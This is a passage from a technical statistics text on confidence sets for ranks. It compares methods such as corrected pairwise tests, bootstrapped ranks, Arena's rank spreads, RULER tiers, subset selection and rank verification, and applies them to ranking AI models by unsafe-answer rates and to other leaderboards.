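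Even with an exact method, a lab can learn little about the ranking from a handful of failures. When it compares five models and corrects for all pairs, it can place a model with no unsafe answers ahead of a particular rival only if that rival gave at least nine unsafe answers.

### Other constructions

In *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020) start from intervals for the scores instead of the differences. The intervals must have a 95% probability of containing all the true scores at once, and two populations count as different if their intervals don't overlap. They developed the method for official statistics such as the US Census Bureau's ranking of states by travel time to work.

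For five models, each interval extends about 2.57 standard errors either side of its estimate. A's interval runs from 0.9% to 3.14% and D's from 3.06% to 6.5%. They overlap slightly, so the method can't rank A ahead of D. It gives each of the first four models a confidence set of ranks 1 to 4. The sets based on differences are narrower for A and D.

Klein and colleagues' method separates two scores only if their intervals don't overlap, which requires the difference to exceed 2.57 times the *sum* of the two standard errors. The standard error of the difference is smaller than that sum, because the errors of two independent scores partly cancel. When the standard errors are equal, the method requires a difference about a third larger than Tukey's does. Mogstad and colleagues prove that its simultaneous sets are never narrower than theirs when there are only two populations, or when all populations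 have the same variance and sample size. In their simulations, its coverage was close to 100%, and its sets were sometimes almost twice as large as theirs. They leave open whether it could give a narrower set for an individual population in other cases.

The Census Bureau has since examined intervals for differences too. *A Joint Confidence Region for a Ranking Based on Differences* (2024) derives properties of both approaches and a condition for comparing them. Klein and colleagues' version still has one practical advantage, because readers can check it from a published chart that shows the joint intervals.

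Al Mohamad and colleagues compute simultaneous sets using Tukey's approach, with a quantile adjusted for unequal standard errors. Coverage is exactly 95% when all the true scores are equal, and higher otherwise. If ties are impossible, the evaluator can therefore get narrower sets by lowering the critical value until coverage is 95% in the worst remaining case, a near-tie of all the models. The assumption that there are no ties is plausible for models with different training, but false if two names on the list belong to the same model.

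*Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) uses a quite different method. It lists every possible order of the models, including ties, and tests each order separately. Three models have 13 possible orders, such as A < B < C, A = B < C and A = B = C. Only one order can be true, so each test can use the full 5% error probability without correcting for the number of tests. Each model's rank set then contains every position the model holds in at least one order that the tests don't reject.

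The drawback is the number of orders, which is 541 for five models and more than 100 million for ten, although shortcuts make the computation feasible for about 50 models. The test compares a whole group of models at once, so several small differences can add up to evidence that no single pair provides. In simulations it tended to do better than Tukey's method when the true scores were close together or the data were noisy, but neither method was better in every case.

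*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets for a Broad Class* (Chandra and Xie, December 2025) proposes simulating the noise in the data instead of resampling the data. For each simulated set of errors, the method finds the true scores that would have produced the observed results and records their order. It collects the orders compatible with the data and guarantees coverage at any sample size. Unlike the exact method for surveys, it isn't limited to counts. But it assumes that no two true scores are equal, and the evaluator must be able to simulate the noise from a known distribution.

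Some AI rankings are based only on votes for the better of two answers, with no separate score for each model. Fan, Lou and colleagues (*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, 2022) estimate a preference score for each item from such votes. They then use a bootstrap to find the quantile of the largest standardized difference and derive ranks from the intervals, much as Mogstad and colleagues do. They prove that their sets are narrower than those from an earlier Bonferroni-type method.

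If there are only a few models and each has many failures, confidence intervals for the pairwise differences, with a stepdown correction, are a sensible default. They are easy to compute, allow ties, and also produce a list of the pairs of models whose order is resolved.

### When rank sets are informative

The same method can give precise ranks or very imprecise ones. Mogstad and colleagues ranked 36 countries by their pupils' reading scores in the 2018 PISA test. Estonia came first with 523 points and a standard error of 1.8, and its marginal set runs from rank 1 to rank 5. Korea came fifth with 514 points, and its set runs from 1 to 11. Mexico and Colombia, with 420 and 412 points, hold the last two places with 95% confidence. Readers can therefore tell which countries do very well or very badly, but not the exact order at the top.

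One ranking in the neighborhood data orders the 50 most populous American commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labor market) by the average income rank that children from poorer families reach as adults. San Francisco came first with 0.457 and Charlotte last with 0.355, each with a standard error of about 0.001. San Francisco's marginal set contains only ranks 1 and 2, and Charlotte's contains ranks 48 to 50.

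Another ranking of the same 50 zones is based on how much each additional year of childhood in a place affects later income, estimated from families that moved. This effect is closer to what parents want to know, but much harder to measure. Seattle came first, with a marginal set from 1 to 38. New Orleans came last, with a set from 14 to 50. The analysis couldn't exclude any of the 50 zones from the top five.

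The spread of the scores relative to their standard errors explains the difference. In the first ranking, the best and worst zones are about 100 standard errors apart. In the second, they are about six apart, with 48 other zones in between. In such a case, confidence sets shrink only slowly as data are added. In a simulation based on the second ranking, the marginal set for the zone with the highest estimate covered more than 70% of the 50 zones on average. With ten times as much data, it still contained seven or eight zones.

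The width of a confidence set for a rank depends on how close together the scores are, as well as how precisely they are estimated. Among all 741 commuting zones in the first ranking, the sets were narrowest near the top and bottom because the scores there were further apart than in the middle, not because they were more precise. Safety evaluations can show the opposite pattern, with near-ties at the top.

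An imprecise score for one model can also widen the confidence sets of others. In a small example with five commuting zones, Albany came last with a standard error of only 0.002, but its set contains ranks 4 and 5. The zone above it, Jordan, has a standard error of 0.050, so the data can't separate the two. If a lab tests one candidate on far fewer prompts than the others, the others' sets can widen in the same way. Wright's *Optimal tightening of the KWW joint confidence region for a ranking* shows how to divide a fixed sample among populations so that the region is tightest in the part of the ranking that matters most.

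A housing program in Seattle and King County helped poorer families move to neighborhoods ranked in roughly the top third by estimated mobility. Mogstad and colleagues showed that a neighborhood's place in that group may reflect chance rather than unusually high mobility.

If the lab tested each model on 4,000 prompts instead of 1,000 and the observed rates stayed the same, every standardized difference would double. The simultaneous sets would then be ranks 1 to 2 for A and B, 3 to 4 for C and D, and 5 for E. To separate A from B as well, the lab would need about 9,800 prompts per model.

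## Can the ranking be read from overlapping error bars or resampled ranks?

Many leaderboards get their rank ranges from one of two shortcuts instead of testing every pair of models. Some draw a confidence interval for each model's score and check which intervals overlap. Others resample the data many times, rank the models each time and report the range of ranks. Both are easy to compute and explain, but neither has 95% coverage in general.

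### Overlapping intervals

On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the site's method in a few steps, the last of which is that models with overlapping confidence intervals count as "statistically indistinguishable". Arena now publishes a "rank spread" based on the same idea. Higher scores are better there, and the spread of a model *M* has two ends:

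- best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above *M*'s upper limit;
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above *M*'s lower limit.

The best rank is the one *M* would hold if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. The worst rank is the one it would hold in the opposite case.

Lower rates are better in the five-model example, so the comparisons are reversed. The 95% intervals run from 1.1% to 2.9% for A, 1.6% to 3.6% for B, 2.5% to 4.9% for C, 3.5% to 6.1% for D and 7.2% to 10.8% for E. B and D overlap by about 0.1 percentage points, while A and D don't overlap. The rank spreads are 1 to 3 for A, 1 to 4 for B and C, 2 to 4 for D, and 5 for E. These spreads are the same as the simultaneous rank sets from the corrected comparisons.

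The agreement is a coincidence of having five models. If two models have the same standard error *s*, their 95% intervals separate when the scores differ by more than 2 × 1.96*s*, or 3.92*s*. The standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so the overlap rule is equivalent to using a critical value of 3.92/√2, or 2.77. That value is fixed, whereas the value needed to limit the familywise error rate to 5% (Tukey's, for equally precise scores) rises with each added model.

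| Number of equally good models | Critical value needed for all pairs | Chance that at least one pair of 95% intervals separates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 4% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 15% |
| 20 | 3.54 | 38% |
| 100 | 4.3 | 98% |

The overlap rule is too strict for a single planned comparison. The intervals of A and C overlap, but their difference of 2.29 standard errors is significant if the lab planned only that comparison. If the true rates equaled the observed ones, the overlap rule would detect the difference in about a third of evaluations, compared with 63% for an ordinary test. The rule is too lax with twenty models, and with a hundred equally good models it would almost always report a difference that doesn't exist.

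The threshold also varies from pair to pair because, as in Klein and colleagues' method, overlap depends on the sum of the two standard errors. If one standard error is five times the other, the effective critical value is 2.31 instead of 2.77. Shared prompts can raise the critical value. When two models answer the same prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference shrinks to *s*, and the intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.92 standard errors.

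How much this matters depends on the leaderboard. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed Arena votes on 45 models, each with more than 2,000 contests, and compared the rank spreads with marginal rank sets that use Holm's correction. The two were identical for 23 models, including the first ten. The corrected set was wider for 21 models and narrower for one. Both methods gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only rank 1, because its lead was many times its standard error. Claude Sonnet 4's range widened from 27–32 to 25–35 with the correction. Each corrected set's guarantee covers only one model, so a guarantee for the whole table would generally need wider sets.

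Arena adds that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap", which is wrong even if the spreads are right. In the same data, OpenAI's o3 has a spread of 2 to 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of 4 to 8. The spreads overlap, but the score intervals don't, because o3's lower limit is 1,076 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's upper limit is 1,070. In the five-model example, A's range of 1 to 3 also overlaps D's range of 2 to 4, although the lab can say with confidence that A is safer than D. A rank range summarizes comparisons with every rival, so overlapping ranges can't show whether a particular pair is resolved. A leaderboard should therefore also publish the list of resolved pairs.

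The original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), corrected for the number of models by using the chi-squared distribution to build one confidence region for all the scores together. Each model's rank was one plus the number of models whose lower limits were above that model's upper limit. With 95% probability, no model in the table gets a worse rank than its true one. The guarantee is one-sided, so a model may well get a better rank than its true one. The paper notes that swapping the upper and lower limits would give the opposite guarantee, that no model gets a better rank than its true one.

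That correction was valid, but it made the intervals wider than necessary. For 50 models, the limits of such a region are about 8.1 standard errors from each score, whereas a Bonferroni correction for 50 intervals puts them only 3.3 standard errors away. The limits are so wide because the region is an ellipsoid, and setting separate limits for each model replaces it with the much larger box that encloses it. In simulations by Mogstad and colleagues, the loss from using an ellipsoid grew with the number of populations.

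A leaderboard can keep the overlap rule if its intervals are longer. For twenty equally precise models with independent scores, intervals extending 2.5 standard errors on either side of each score would give the right error rate for the table as a whole.

### Ranking the resampled data

The second shortcut is to bootstrap the ranks. For each model, a computer draws 1,000 answers at random from the 1,000 the model gave, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes the unsafe rates, ranks the models, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of a model's ranks is then used as its confidence set. According to Mogstad and colleagues, the "range of ranks" published in the PISA school study came from this kind of bootstrap.

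Three equally safe models, X, Y and Z, are enough to show the problem. Suppose that by bad luck X scores two standard errors worse than both of the others. The resamples scatter around these observed scores, not the true ones, so every resample carries over X's bad luck. X comes first only when it beats both Y and Z in the same resample, which happens 2.3% of the time. The middle 95% of X's resampled ranks therefore excludes rank 1, even though X is as safe as Y and Z and would come first in a third of new evaluations.

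X trails each rival by only 1.4 standard errors of the difference, which isn't significant even without a correction. Ranking resampled data can therefore be less strict than testing pairs with no correction, because failing to beat several rivals at once is not evidence that any particular rival is better. Across repeated evaluations of three tied models with normally distributed errors, the middle 95% of resampled ranks contains rank 1 about 92% of the time and all three tied positions about 85% of the time.

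Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, describe this fault as bias combined with overconfidence. In their example with five tied variables, one scores a standard error above its true value and the other four score exactly at theirs. The high-scoring variable's rank averages 1.95 across resamples but would average 3 across new samples. The variance of its rank across resamples is also too small, at 1.4 instead of 2.

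The failure gets worse as more models tie. The middle 95% of a model's resampled ranks includes rank 1 only if the model comes first in at least 2.5% of the resamples. The models' shares of first places add up to 100%, so at most 40 models can reach 2.5%. If 100 models are equally safe, all of them have a true rank of 1, so at least 60 of the 100 sets wrongly exclude it. Mogstad and colleagues prove a similar result for one-sided sets. Coverage is too low whenever more than two populations tie, and it tends to zero as the number of tied populations grows.

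Neuhof and Benjamini ran simulations with 10 or 30 models, some of which they forced to tie. Averaged over the settings, the bootstrap sets covered the true ranks 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for pairwise tests with Holm's correction. With more data, the bootstrap's coverage was still short of the nominal 95%. For 10 independent models, it was about 71% with 10 observations per model and about 77% with 200. For 30 models, it was about 57% in both cases.

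Part of that shortfall arises because Neuhof and Benjamini count a set as correct only if it contains every position the tied models share. But the corrected tests passed under the same strict definition.

Without ties, the bootstrap had 98% coverage in these simulations and gave narrower sets than the corrected tests. Hall and Miller also prove that it identifies the right rank when the true scores are distinct and the samples are large enough. It therefore works when the order is already clear, but it is a poor choice at the top of a safety ranking, where several models may be nearly tied.

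### Smoothing and smaller resamples

The bootstrap of ranks fails because a model's rank changes by a full place when a rival goes from slightly worse to slightly better. Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, replace this jump with a gradual change and combine the smoothed rank with resampling. If an exactly tied rival counts as half a place, each of three tied models has a smoothed rank of 2, and small errors in the scores no longer move it by whole places.

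The evaluator must set how gradual the change is, using a tuning parameter called a bandwidth. If the change is too abrupt, the original problem returns, and if it is too gradual, the method treats real differences as ties. Mogstad and colleagues describe the choice of bandwidth as delicate, and their own method needs no such parameter.

Hall and Miller keep the ordinary rank but resample fewer observations than the evaluation collected, a method called the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap. If each resample contains a quarter of the prompts, its standard errors are twice as large, so a lead that arose by chance is only half as large relative to the noise, while large real differences still stand out.

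Ranking the models on resamples smaller than the full data provably gives the right distribution of ranks in large samples if, for every pair of models, the true difference is either large compared with the noise in the small resample or negligible compared with the noise in the full data. The method can fail for differences in between. An evaluator can't check this condition, because it concerns the true scores, and near-ties between competing models may well violate it.

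The size of the resample also considerably affects the width of the intervals. Hall and Miller ranked 75 schools in New South Wales by the share of final-year exams in which pupils earned a credit. With ordinary resampling, the 95% intervals for the schools' ranks were more than 14 places wide on average. When they resampled 35.5% of each school's exams, a share chosen by their tuning method, the intervals were 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

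### RULER's rank probabilities and tiers

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) applies the smaller-resample method to AI leaderboards. Its report format, RULER, gives the probability of each rank for each model, an interval holding the middle 80% of its resampled ranks, and a grouping of models into tiers. Each tier starts with the highest-placed model not yet assigned and adds the next models on the list as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. RULER also adjusts the scores for the luck involved in being ranked highly.

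The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, with results for 173 systems. Two systems tied for first place at 79.2%, and a third scored 78.8%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third system in 26.4%. Both leaders had 80% intervals from rank 1 to 6. The first tier contained 13 systems, so the leaderboard gives little reason to prefer the top system to the next few.

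A rank probability of 30.5% estimates how often the system would come first if someone repeated the evaluation with 500 new tasks, not the probability that the system is truly the best. An 80% interval is also not guaranteed to contain the true rank 80% of the time. Suppose twenty models are equally good and equally variable, and the resampling works perfectly. Each model then takes each of the twenty places 5% of the time. The middle 80% of its ranks runs from 2 to 18, so none of the intervals contains rank 1, even though all twenty models are tied for best.

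In the twenty-model case, all the intervals overlap, so the method correctly puts the models in one tier. Xu and colleagues prove that the probability of recovering the true tiers approaches one as the number of tasks grows, if models within a tier are exactly equal and the gaps between tiers are fixed. They call this assumption a deliberate idealization. The theorem gives no error rate for a finite test. The size of the leading tier also depends on how much of the rank distribution the intervals include. On SWE-bench Verified, that tier grows from 13 systems with 80% intervals to 15 at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%.

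The resamples are also fairly large. The theory requires their share of the tasks to shrink toward zero as the number of tasks, *N*, grows, but Xu and colleagues set the resample size to *N*^0.9. For 500 tasks, that is 268, or more than half. A benchmark would need ten billion tasks for the share to fall to a tenth. The resamples therefore keep much of any lead that arose by chance.

With 1,000 prompts per model, the lab in the five-model example would resample 501. The 80% intervals would be ranks 1 to 2 for A, 1 to 3 for B, 2 to 4 for C, 3 to 4 for D and 5 for E. They match the uncorrected rank sets and exclude C from first place, while the corrected sets allow it. RULER is useful for showing how easily an order could change in a new test, but a lab that wants a known error rate when it rules out a candidate should use corrected pairwise comparisons.

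### Bayesian rank probabilities

A Bayesian analysis does give a probability that A is the safest. The evaluator chooses a prior distribution for the true unsafe rates and updates it with the test results. A computer then draws many sets of possible true rates from the updated distribution. The share of sets in which A has the lowest rate estimates the probability that A is the safest, given the data and the prior.

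The answer can depend heavily on the prior. With a flat prior, which treats all possible rates as equally plausible beforehand, the draws scatter around the observed scores almost exactly as bootstrap resamples do. The probability that A is safer than B is then about 81%. If the candidates are instead versions of one model, the lab might expect their true rates to differ with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. With that prior, the same data give a probability of about 68%, because the observed difference is more likely to be due to chance.

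If the prior is accurate, the probabilities are right on average, so among many comparisons in which the analysis gives 68%, the favored model is safer in about 68%. But this doesn't ensure 95% coverage for every possible set of true scores. With a flat prior, the analysis fails as the bootstrap does when many models are tied. Al Mohamad and colleagues also note that Bayesian methods can fail to cover the true ranks under ties or near-ties. Most priors assign zero probability to exact ties, so an analysis comparing two names for the same model would always give some probability that one is safer.

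A lab choosing a model internally may find a probability based on an explicit prior more useful than a rank set, since the prior can reflect what the lab already knows about its candidates. A developer making a public claim would have to publish the prior and show how the result changes under other priors, because a reader who expects different gaps between models could reach a different probability from the same data.

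## Which models could still be the best?

A company can learn from an evaluation which candidates could be the safest, even if much of the ranking remains uncertain. In Mogstad and colleagues' example of five commuting zones, Linton has an estimated mobility of 0.608 and the next zone has 0.443. With 95% confidence, Linton is the only zone that could be the best, but Gordon, Trenton and Jordan could each hold any rank from 2 to 4.

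Testing every pair of models is an indirect way to find the best one. Painsky (2025) points out in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* that such tests typically show something like A beats C and B beats E, but leave the other comparisons unresolved. Methods designed to identify the best model need far fewer comparisons, and so a milder correction for multiple testing.

### Only the best model's comparisons count

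Let *b* be a model with the lowest true unsafe rate. Chance can make *b* look less safe than some of its rivals. Suppose the evaluator chooses a critical value *c* such that, with 95% probability,

(θ̂_b − θ̂ₖ) − (θ_b − θₖ) ≤ *c* × *s*_bk for every rival *k*.

No rival is safer than *b*, so the true difference θ_b − θₖ is never positive. When the inequality holds, *b* therefore trails no rival by more than *c* standard errors. The evaluator can drop every model that trails some rival by more than that. The evaluator doesn't need to know which model is *b*, because the rule is the same for every model and the only possible mistake is dropping *b*. The remaining models include *b* with at least 95% probability.

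With five candidates, only four comparisons have to be correct, each in one direction, so the critical value is the one-sided Bonferroni value of 2.24 instead of the 2.81 for all ten pairs. With 14 models, the two values are 2.67 and 3.46.

In the lab's data, C, D and E trail A by 2.29, 3.47 and 6.95 standard errors, so all three drop out of the set. B trails A by only 0.90 and stays. The company can narrow its choice to A and B, which the simultaneous rank sets didn't allow. But the exclusion of C depends on the choice of test. Fisher's exact test of A against C gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015, above the 0.0125 (0.05/4) threshold, so C would stay in the set under exact tests.

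*Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference* (Kim and Ramdas, 2025) traces work on this problem back at least to Bechhofer in 1954 and Gupta in 1956. Gupta's approach, developed further in a 1965 article, is called subset selection. For normally distributed scores with equal standard errors, it keeps every model whose score is within a fixed distance of the best observed score. For five models, calculating that distance from the exact joint distribution of the four score differences lowers the critical value from 2.24 to 2.16. The set always includes the model with the best observed score, and its size depends on the data.

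Subset selection also works when "best" means something other than the lowest average. Painsky considers algorithms tested on many datasets and looks for the one most likely to come first on a new dataset. If the leading algorithm came first on a share *p̂* of *n* datasets, the large-sample 95% set contains every algorithm whose share is at least

*p̂* − 2 × 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

If a model came first on 40 of 100 test suites, the set would contain every model that came first on at least 21. The formula doesn't include the number of competitors. Counting first places can be misleading about safety, though, because a model could narrowly win most suites and behave very badly on the others.

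### Planning for a lead that matters

In Bechhofer's method, indifference-zone selection, the evaluator chooses an indifference margin δ before the evaluation. This is the largest difference in true score that they regard as unimportant. They then collect enough data that the best model will come first with 95% probability if its true score is at least δ higher than every rival's, and select the model with the highest observed score.

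The hardest case is the one in which every rival is exactly δ worse than the best model. For equally precise, normally distributed scores, the required number of prompts per model is then

*n* = 2*c*²σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result and *c* is the same 2.16 as in Gupta's rule. With unsafe rates near 3% and a margin of one percentage point, the lab would need about 2,700 prompts per model. A margin of half a point would require about 10,900.

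With 1,000 prompts per model, the guarantee holds only for leads of about 1.6 points or more. If the best model's lead is smaller, another candidate may well come first, but the inequality for *b* limits how much worse that candidate can be. If the selected model scored at least as well as *b*, and the test made *b* look at most 1.6 points worse relative to any rival than it really is, the selected model's true rate can't be more than 1.6 points above that of *b*. So the lab has a 95% chance of choosing a model within 1.6 points of the safest, even when it can't be confident of choosing the safest one.

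### How far each model is from the best

Hsu's multiple comparisons with the best, a method from the 1980s, gives a confidence interval for the difference between each model and the safest of the others. The difference is positive if the model is less safe than that rival and negative if the model is the safest of all.

The intervals follow from the same inequality for *b*, which implies that θⱼ − θ_b is at most θ̂ⱼ − θ̂_b + *c* × *s*ⱼ_b for any other model *j*. The evaluator doesn't know *b* but has a set that contains it, so the upper limit for *j* is the largest value of θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ + *c* × *s*ⱼₖ over the other models *k* in the set, or zero if none is positive. The lower limit is zero for models outside the set. For a model in the set, it is the largest value of θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ − *c* × *s*ⱼₖ over all rivals *k*. All the intervals are correct together with 95% probability, without further correction.

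| Model | Unsafe rate minus that of the safest other model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A | −2.1 to 0.9 |
| B | −0.9 to 2.1 |
| C | 0 to 3.4 |
| D | 0 to 4.6 |
| E | 0 to 9.3 |

These intervals use the critical value of 2.24. If the lab deploys A, it can be confident that no other candidate's true unsafe rate is more than 0.9 points lower. This limit is tighter than the 1.6 points the lab could promise before testing because it takes A's observed lead into account. For a company that cares about the size of a mistake, the intervals are more useful than the list "A and B".

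### One best model or all of them

When several models tie for first place, "the set contains the best model" can mean different things. Kim and Ramdas distinguish two main guarantees. Under pointwise coverage, each best model, considered separately, has at least a 95% chance of being in the set. Under uniform coverage, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing all the best models. They also mention a weaker guarantee, that the set contains at least one of them. The three guarantees are the same if only one model is best.

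The one-sided rule with four comparisons has pointwise coverage, because the argument for *b* holds for each best model separately but not for all of them together. Suppose ten models are equally safe and their scores are independent and equally precise. With Gupta's critical value for ten models, 2.42, each model stays in the set in 95% of evaluations, but all ten stay in together in only about 69%.

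Pointwise coverage is enough for a company that will deploy one model, since any of the safest models will do. A public body that publishes a list of "models that may be the safest" has a reason to want a stronger guarantee, because any developer wrongly left off could justifiably complain. In the example with ten models, each developer has only a 5% chance of being wrongly left off, but there is a 31% chance that this happens to at least one of them.

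Mogstad and colleagues' method for the top τ places has uniform coverage. With τ = 1, it tests for each model the hypothesis that no rival is safer. The first critical value must allow for all the models being tied, so in the five-model example it is about 2.7, the same as when comparing all pairs. D and E trail A by more than that, so the method removes them. It then recalculates the critical value for A, B and C, each compared with its four rivals. With these 12 one-sided comparisons, the Bonferroni value would be 2.64, and the simulated value is slightly lower. C trails A by only 2.29, so it stays in the set with A and B.

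C would stay in this set even if the correction were no stricter than necessary. If A, B and C were equally good and their scores equally precise, one of them would still trail another by at least 2.29 standard errors in about 6% of evaluations. A rule that dropped a model for trailing by that much would therefore include all three only about 94% of the time, short of the guaranteed 95%.

The csranks software uses a simpler method, which computes a one-sided rank set for every model, with simultaneous coverage, and keeps the models whose sets include rank τ. Chetverikov and colleagues note that the direct method has given smaller sets in simulations but takes more computation. Both methods give A, B and C for the lab.

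### The model confidence set

Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set (2011) is also designed to include every model tied for best. The procedure starts with all the candidates and tests whether they perform equally well. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the worst-performing model and tests the rest again. It stops when the test no longer rejects equality, and the remaining models form the set.

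When the test statistic is the largest standardized difference, the lab's calculation takes three steps. The largest difference among all five models is 6.95, above the critical value of 2.73, so the procedure removes E. Among the remaining four it is 3.47, above the critical value of 2.57, so the procedure removes D. Among A, B and C it is 2.29, just below the critical value of 2.34, so the procedure stops and keeps all three.

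Each test can use the full 5% error probability. If the procedure has removed all the inferior models first, the only test that can wrongly reject equality is the one that compares exactly the models tied for best.

Kim and Ramdas report a gap in the published proof and credit Johanna Ziegel with pointing it out. The proof assumes that the tests behave well for any fixed group of models, but the procedure applies them to groups selected using the data. The gap seems easy to close when the number of models and their true scores are fixed, because there are only finitely many possible groups, and in each one the probability of removing a best model before an inferior one tends to zero as the data grow. But that argument doesn't cover near-ties in a finite test, where the procedure can easily remove the best model before an inferior one.

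The method is also slow. Kim and Ramdas found that the standard implementation, with 5,000 bootstrap samples, took more than ten minutes for 100 models and 1,000 observations. The csranks software took about a hundredth of a second.

### Many candidates

With hundreds of candidates, even correcting for just one model's rivals makes it much harder to rule that model out. Comparing each model only with its strongest rival would take a single test with the ordinary one-sided critical value of 1.645, but the comparison is unfair if the same data are used to identify that rival and to test against it. Among 100 equally good models, the luckiest of any model's 99 rivals scores on average about 2.5 standard errors better than its true score. A model that scored exactly its true score would trail that rival by about 1.8 standard errors of the difference, so the test would wrongly exclude it.

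Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, looked for a way to choose the rival without this bias. One simple approach is to set aside each prompt in turn, find the strongest rival on all the other prompts, and compare the two models on the prompt set aside. The sum of these comparisons does not follow a normal distribution when changing a single prompt can change which rival is strongest. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 50 tied candidates and 100 observations.

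Their solution replaces the strongest rival with a weighted average of all rivals. When prompt *i* is set aside, rival *k* receives a weight proportional to

exp(−λ × θ̂ₖ^(−i)),

where θ̂ₖ^(−i) is the rival's average score on the other prompts and lower scores are better. Good rivals count for more, but a single prompt can change the weights only slightly. The technique comes from differential privacy, a field that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. If the model under test is one of the best, its true score is no worse than any weighted average of its rivals' scores, so one test at 1.645 is enough.

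The tuning parameter λ sets how much extra weight the best rivals get. At zero, the test compares the model with the plain average of its rivals and has little power to exclude it. If λ grows faster than the square root of the number of prompts, the instability returns and the set becomes too small. Zhang and colleagues prove pointwise coverage in large samples when scores are bounded, λ grows more slowly than that square root, and no model's score is almost exactly a combination of the others'. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that the last condition can fail when the candidates are highly correlated. It may fail for versions of one model that answer nearly every prompt alike.

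Kim and Ramdas instead split the prompts in half. They use one half to identify each model's strongest rival and the other half to test the model against that rival, with a critical value of 1.645. Picking the wrong rival makes an inferior model harder to exclude but can't invalidate the test, because a best model is no worse than any rival. The method has pointwise coverage for any number of candidates, allows ties and strong correlations, and needs no tuning parameter.

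The drawback is that the test uses only half the data. A critical value of 1.645 on half the prompts is equivalent to about 2.33 on all of them, which is also the Bonferroni value for five rivals. With fewer rivals, splitting the data makes it harder to exclude a model than the Bonferroni correction does, but with many more it can make it considerably easier. In the five-model example, if both halves showed the same rates as the full data, C would trail A by 1.62 standard errors and narrowly stay in the set.

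Kim and Ramdas tested the methods on 100 simulated candidates with 1,000 observations each. In one setting, the model under test was worse than the best by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other candidates' true scores varied widely. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method correctly excluded the model.

| Method | Uncorrelated scores | Strongly correlated scores |
|---|---|---|
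| Bonferroni | 29% | 5% |
| csranks | 36% | 98% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 43% | 69% |
| Kim and Ramdas, one split | 37% | 93% |
| Kim and Ramdas, average of ten splits | 59% | 99% |
| Model confidence set | 5% | 14% |

The two rows for Kim and Ramdas's method refer to the version that chooses the rival by standardized difference. Most methods benefit from correlation, but the Bonferroni test in this comparison didn't. A lab that gives every candidate the same prompts should therefore use a method that accounts for the correlation.

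In another setting, three rivals were slightly better than the model under test and the other 96 were much worse. With uncorrelated scores, csranks excluded the model in only 7% of runs and the split-sample method in 21%, or 30% with ten splits. Even the much worse models enlarge a correction that covers all rivals. A lab can avoid this if, before seeing any results, it removes the models it would never deploy. Zhang and colleagues' method excluded the model more often, in 43% of runs, but when the model was tied for best, the method wrongly excluded it in 7% of runs instead of 5%.

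### Declaring a winner

A developer may want to claim only that the top-scoring model is strictly better than all the others. Testing this claim is called rank verification, and under certain conditions it requires no correction for the number of rivals. Gutmann and Maymin proved in 1987 that, for independent, normally distributed scores with equal standard errors, an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough. If the winner leads by more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference, the developer can declare it the best with at most a 5% chance of error. Hung and Fithian extended the result to a broad class of other distributions in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (2016).

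The test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, even though the data choose both the winner and the runner-up, because only one model can win. An error occurs when a model that isn't strictly the best wins and passes the test. If each such model passes in at most 5% of the evaluations it wins, the overall error rate can't exceed 5%, however many models there are.

Suppose such a model has won and we compare it with one that is truly at least as good. In the worst case the two are equally good, so before the evaluation the difference between their scores is distributed symmetrically around zero. Given that the first model won, only the positive half of that distribution remains, so the probability of any large lead doubles. For a lead above 1.96 standard errors, it rises from 2.5% to 5%. The test must therefore be two-sided, even though the claim has a direction.

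A model that is truly better than the winner may have come third or lower. The winner's lead over that model is larger than its lead over the runner-up, but part of the larger lead is unsurprising, because the winner also had to beat the runner-up. When standard errors are equal, the comparison with the runner-up always gives the largest p-value, so a winner that passes that test also passes the others.

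When all models are equal, adding more of them makes a false declaration less likely. With two equal models, the winner passes in 5% of evaluations. With ten, it passes in about 0.1%, because the runner-up has usually been lucky too and scores close to the winner. By contrast, comparing every pair of ten equal models with the same critical value of 1.96 gave a 63% error rate.

Rank verification can fail badly when standard errors differ. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five candidates. Four have nearly equal true scores, measured precisely. The fifth has a slightly higher true score, measured very imprecisely. In many evaluations, noise puts the fifth candidate well down the list, and the winner may then be clearly better than the runner-up without being the best. The test's error rate is at least 34.4% instead of 5%. A lab could create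 the same problem by testing a promising new model on far fewer prompts than the others.

Goldwasser and colleagues correct the test by calculating a p-value against each rival, given that the winner won, and using the largest. This requires no further correction for the number of rivals. In one outcome of their example, the test against the runner-up gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the corrected test gives 0.42 because of the imprecise candidate. The correction still assumes independent, normally distributed scores, so it doesn't directly cover models that answer the same prompts.

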